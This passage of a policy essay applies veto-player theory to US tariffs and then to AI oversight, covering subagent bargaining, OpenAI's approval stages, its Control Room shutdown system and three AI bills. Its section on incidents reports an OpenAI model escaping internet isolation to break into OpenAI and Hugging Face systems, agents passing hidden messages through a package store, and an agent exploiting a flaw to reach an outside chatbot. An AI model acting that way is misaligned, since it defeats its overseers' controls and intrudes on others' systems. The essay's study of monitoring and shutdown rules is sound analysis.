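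The ruling did change how the president must proceed. Section 301 requires an investigation and an invitation for public comment before the administration acts, whereas IEEPA had let Trump change rates with a signature. Roberts observed that when Congress has delegated its tariff powers, it has set strict limits on them. Section 301 sets no maximum rate, though, and its limits have done little to protect Canada. In the summer of 2026 Trump imposed a 50 percent tariff on roughly $20 billion of Canadian goods. On September 8 he banned some Canadian imports altogether, according to *TPC Tariff Tracker* (McClelland and Wong 2026). Seven months earlier the House had voted to end a 35 percent tariff on Canada.

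The president moderated some of his tariffs, but rarely because of Congress. In April 2025 he paused many of the worldwide tariffs after investors sold US government bonds. He eased tariffs on Canadian goods in nine product categories shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans lost both chambers in those elections, and exit polls showed deep dissatisfaction with tariffs. Bondholders and voters cannot formally veto a tariff, but they could make it harder for him to keep one.

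If Congress did nothing, the IEEPA tariffs continued but the Section 122 tariffs ended. Congress's reluctance to vote therefore had opposite effects under the two laws, even though the president, the members of Congress and their vetoes were the same.

The Trade Review Act, a bill that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in April 2025, would apply the Section 122 rule much more widely. According to ModernAction's *Section 122 tariff sunset after Supreme Court tariff ruling*, new duties would end after 60 days unless Congress approved them. In the numerical example, a president could still set the tariff at 55, but it would return to 30 two months later because the majorities would not approve it. *Chadha* is no obstacle, because Congress would vote to approve the president's action and would not need to cancel it.

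The bill would have drawbacks. A president facing a real emergency might need a tariff for longer than 60 days while Congress was deadlocked, and trading partners might refuse to bargain over a tariff they expected to disappear. For the bill to become law, Trump would have to sign it, limiting his own power, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Winning control of both chambers in November does not by itself give the Democrats the 67 votes needed for an override in a full Senate.

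## Vetoes inside and around AI systems

An AI developer can act first and leave governments to react, as Trump did with his tariffs, and an AI system that is already running can act before its developer notices. Some people are reassured that many engineers, managers, customers and officials would have to go along with a dangerous system before it got very far. They may believe that having many decision-makers slows an optimizer down, a view with well-known defenders. They may also believe that a system with an extreme aim would end up doing something near the middle of what everyone wants, but that view is hard to find in print.

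### Corporations and slow institutions

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) comes closest to the claim about goals. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity's future. The basic case is that AI systems more capable than people will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people, and that the systems will be able to overpower humanity.

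One of Grace's objections was to replace "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue profit, they can do things no individual can, and profit isn't the same as human welfare. By the same reasoning, corporations will destroy the world, which few people expect. Grace allowed that there may be good reasons why they won't. Corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, and they may be too stupid or too incoherent to pursue profit single-mindedly. But anyone making the case against AI then has to explain why these restraints would not apply to AI systems too.

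In Grace's example, people rein in a corporation through something like a veto. A manager who wants to bribe an official may need help from an accountant, a lawyer and a bank, any of whom can refuse. But Grace claimed only that the argument about AI has a gap, which is easier to defend than the claim that such refusals make a company's aims moderate.

The history of companies gives little support to the claim that many veto players produce moderate outcomes. Tobacco companies had boards, lawyers and thousands of employees, yet they went on selling cigarettes for decades after their own scientists had linked smoking to cancer. The people inside these firms whose consent mattered mostly wanted the firms to make money. In Tsebelis's terms, their preferences were so similar that most of them were absorbed, meaning that their vetoes added no further constraint. Much of the eventual restraint came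 from outside, through courts, taxes and regulators. Copies of one AI model may have even more similar preferences. In 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If such agents share one goal, they count as a single veto player however many there are.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that stating the case for risk slightly differently avoids them. They also thought that the alignment techniques of the time, which aim to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, would probably not prevent a catastrophe.

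Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend the claim about speed more fully in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit the pace more than technical progress will. They also describe established institutions as an important source of stability in a turbulent period. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument about speed to dangerous goals, arguing that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

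This is close to what Tsebelis means by policy stability, and it has the same limit, because it slows a policy without changing where it is heading. If a system pushes a policy from 50 toward 100 at five points a year, the policy gets there in ten years. If slow institutions cut that to one point a year, it takes fifty. The extra forty years are valuable if people use them to change the system or its direction, but any correction also has to pass through the same slow institutions. Kapoor and colleagues do not expect stability to be enough, so they say that institutions need serious reform and that society should become better at withstanding harm.

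None of these writers makes the strong claim that having many decision-makers turns an extreme goal into a moderate one. People may still assume it without saying so, and it is precise enough to test on a small example.

### Two parts that must both agree

The example comes from a debate about what an AI system with several goals would be like. Researchers often describe an agent by a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world, and assume that the agent picks the highest-scoring state it can reach. The usual justification is that anyone whose choices fit no such scores can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same fruit and less money.

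John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* that an agent can avoid exploitation even if its preferences don't fit a single set of scores. He imagined an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. It never trades one for the other, so nobody can exploit it, but no set of scores for pizzas describes it. Wentworth showed that such an agent can be pictured as a committee of subagents, each with its own scores, that makes a trade only when no member objects, so each subagent is a veto player.

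Suppose an agent has two parts that must both agree to any change, and the parts score four states as follows.

| State | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

If the agent starts at A, it stays there. Part 1 would lose four points by moving to the compromise C, so it vetoes that move, and it vetoes B for the same reason. If the agent starts at B, part 2 vetoes moves to A and C. The agent would also stay at C once it got there, because every other state is worse for at least one part.

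If the agent starts at E, both parts gain from any of the other three states, so they accept the first one proposed, and the agent stays there. If A, B and C are equally likely to be proposed first, the agent ends at the compromise one time in three. If part 1 always makes the first proposal, it proposes A, and part 2 accepts because one point is better than none. Two parts with opposed aims and equal vetoes can therefore settle permanently on almost exactly what one of them wants.

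The vetoes do protect each part from losses. If a new state were worth 20 to part 1 and nothing to part 2, part 2 would block the move from A, even though it would lose only one point. Someone might deliberately design an AI system this way, with one part whose goal is to finish tasks and another whose goal is to keep people safe. The second part would block any change that made people less safe, but how much protection that gives depends on how safe they were to begin with.

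### What the parts gain from a contract

Wentworth regarded markets as a real case of something that nobody can easily exploit and no utility function describes. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, argued with him about this and published a version of their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, Wentworth conceded that the 2019 claim was wrong. An agent that will not trade in either direction follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would serve it better by its own standards. Its parts can find that better strategy by making a contract before they know which state they will be in.

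With the scores in the table, the parts have nothing to gain from a deal made beforehand, because A, B and C each add up to 10. If the agent is equally likely to start at A or B, each part gets 5 on average, the same as C would give it. A better compromise, D, would be worth 7 to each part. Once the agent is at A, part 1 will still veto D, since 7 is less than 9. But if the parts agree beforehand to accept D wherever the agent starts, each gets 7 instead of an average of 5.

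A contract can help even when the odds are lopsided. Suppose the agent has a 90 percent chance of starting at A and a 10 percent chance of starting at B. With vetoes and no contract, part 1 expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 and part 2 expects 1.8. Part 1 would reject a contract that always moves the agent to D, because D gives it only 7. But the parts can agree on a lottery that always moves the agent from B to D, and moves it from A to D 30 percent of the time. The agent then ends at A 63 percent of the time and at D 37 percent of the time, which raises part 1's expected payoff to 8.26 and part 2's to 3.22.

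An agent whose parts have made every such deal behaves as if its only goal were to maximise a weighted total of the parts' scores. In the lottery, part 1's score counts three times as much as part 2's. A is therefore worth 3 × 9 + 1 = 28 and D is worth 3 × 7 + 7 = 28, so the agent is willing to end at either. If part 1's score counted any more, the agent would always choose A.

Vetoes inside a system can't be relied on to keep it from becoming an optimizer, because its parts have a reason to turn it into one. The combined goal may not be moderate either. With the original scores, any unequal weighting makes A or B the best state, rather than the compromise C. If part 1's score counts double, A is worth 19, C 15 and B 11. The weights depend on where the parts expect to start. The lottery favored part 1 because it was likely to start at A, so the contract carries the advantage of the status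 quo into the new goal.

Wentworth and Lorell sketch their argument without fully proving it, and it depends on some conditions. A part that is certain to start at A has no reason to sign a contract. The parts also need some way to keep their promises, because after the agent lands at A, part 1 would rather cancel the deal. Ann and Ben faced the same problem in Nunnari's committee. Parts of a single program might keep promises better if they could inspect or rewrite one another. But nobody has shown that current AI systems contain parts that bargain in this way, so the example shows only what vetoes and contracts can do in principle.

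### Approval steps at OpenAI

Vetoes around an AI system are much easier to observe, because companies have begun to publish their procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages for the company's most capable models. Staff first train and test a model in isolated computing environments, then may use it in their ordinary work, and finally the public gets access. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

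A refusal at one of these steps is useful because it leaves the model where it is, with less reach than the proposal would give it. Hamilton's argument about errors also works best in this situation. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a release, and each has an 80 percent chance of spotting a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the danger less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If each also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, about 27 percent of safe models will be rejected. That may be acceptable when a mistaken release could do serious damage and a mistaken refusal only means another round of tests.

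Real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since they read the same test results and work for the same company. It is also uncertain how many of them hold a veto. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, the group was not a veto player, because it made recommendations that the company's leaders could overrule. OpenAI writes these approval rules and can change them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, says that the company will keep developing the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach.

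The stage at which a veto stops a model also matters. A model that OpenAI's staff use can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk. If reviewers refuse to release such a model to the public, they keep it away from hostile users, but it stays connected to the systems that OpenAI uses to build later models.

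In July 2026, during an internal test of its hacking skills, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No release review would have caught the model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it and so needed nobody's consent to a release. The agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they left messages for each other in a service that OpenAI used to store software packages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

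The incident also weakens the argument that AI systems must earn access to anything important, because this one took access nobody had given it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that their argument is about how a whole economy adopts AI, and that a single break-in, which security staff began handling within days, does not disprove it.

A different kind of veto applies when an AI system proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it. The system is then in the position of the Oregon school superintendent. OpenAI, for example, generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses risky operations and refers them back to the user. A person who urgently needs a program repaired may accept a repair that is far from what they would have chosen. They may also rely on the system to tell them what will happen if they refuse. They are safer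 if they can ask for a different proposal or do without one.

### When the system is already running

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent training on an information-search exercise found a flaw in how its environment handled internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the job kept running for roughly another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

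During those hours the agent needed no one's approval to continue. Doing nothing would have kept a new model out of public use, but here it kept the agent running. The earlier example of the three reviewers shows how much this difference matters.

| Rule for stopping a running system | Chance that a dangerous system is stopped | Chance that a safe system is stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51% | 0.1% |
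| Any one of them can act | 99% | 27% |

The same reviewers, with the same error rates, caught 99 percent of dangerous models when all of them had to approve a release, but they miss about half of the dangerous systems when all of them have to approve a shutdown. To get the same protection, the company would have to let any reviewer stop the system alone and accept the same 27 percent rate of false alarms.

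OpenAI has since changed what happens by default. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the research jobs in which models produce output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output is also designed to stop if the system itself fails. Because a faster switch would not shorten the hours people spend deliberating, monitors now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

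OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Under such a rule, a run would end unless someone justified continuing it. OpenAI is still developing a framework for this and describes full safety cases as a goal.

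These measures limit what a system can do without changing its goal. A model halted for a week resumes with the same aims unless its developers retrain it in the meantime. Halting is also a safe default only while people can manage without the system. A research job can stop at any moment with little harm, but stopping software that balances a power grid might cause a blackout. As more services rely on AI, halting may no longer be a safe default, and the people who can halt a system will be less willing to do so.

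### Three bills and a status quo that keeps moving

Companies choose these procedures themselves because no federal law specifies what a frontier model must pass before release. As of early December 2026, none of the three major proposals in Congress had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

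| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (House) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Senate) | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (House) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

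Until one of them passes, the status quo consists of developers' own decisions, state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and whatever the administration does on its own authority. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. As with the tariffs, a president can change such arrangements without Congress, and the next president can drop them.

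*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The same week, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Bipartisan support did not bring their bill to a vote, because the leaders control the agenda.

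Delay has not always helped developers, however. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, produced a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

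The draft was narrower than the state laws in some ways and broader in others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. But the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm.

Trahan and Obernolte's next version, the original FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. People who wanted strict rules therefore gained something from the failure of the earlier drafts, because the later bills were better by their standards. A veto is worth more to its holder when a better proposal is likely to follow, as Oregon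 voters hoped when they rejected a first budget. It also does more harm when the problem grows in the meantime.

The problem is growing with AI because a rule that lets developers decide covers more powerful systems every few months, whereas segregation laws stayed much the same while senators blocked the bills against them. Hashim and colleagues make a similar complaint about the SAFE AI Act, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

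OpenAI says that it will develop standards with other leading labs "with or without government support". The company says these voluntary standards should cover when to slow or stop development, but they could be strict or lax, and a company that finds them too burdensome can leave. Either way, the labs would set the status quo, which would stand unless Congress agreed to change it. A poll for Transformer, the publication where Hashim and colleagues work, found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown in AI. If that is right, the current default is some distance from what the middle of the electorate wants, though a poll cannot show how much voters would give up to get a slowdown.

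With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate on any of these bills unless they abolish the filibuster. If Trump vetoes one, they will need eleven Republican senators to override him, as well as two-thirds of the House. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer in early December, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Trump might sign a law that resembles what his administration already does, but he would then lose the freedom to stop doing it.

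The three bills also differ in what would happen if the regulator did nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model without approval, so an overworked or divided regulator would keep the model off the market. If the regulator only had the power to block releases, the same inaction would let the model through. The approval rule would protect better against a dangerous model, but it would also hold back a model that could help doctors or find security flaws, and the people waiting for that model would have no say in the regulator's decision.
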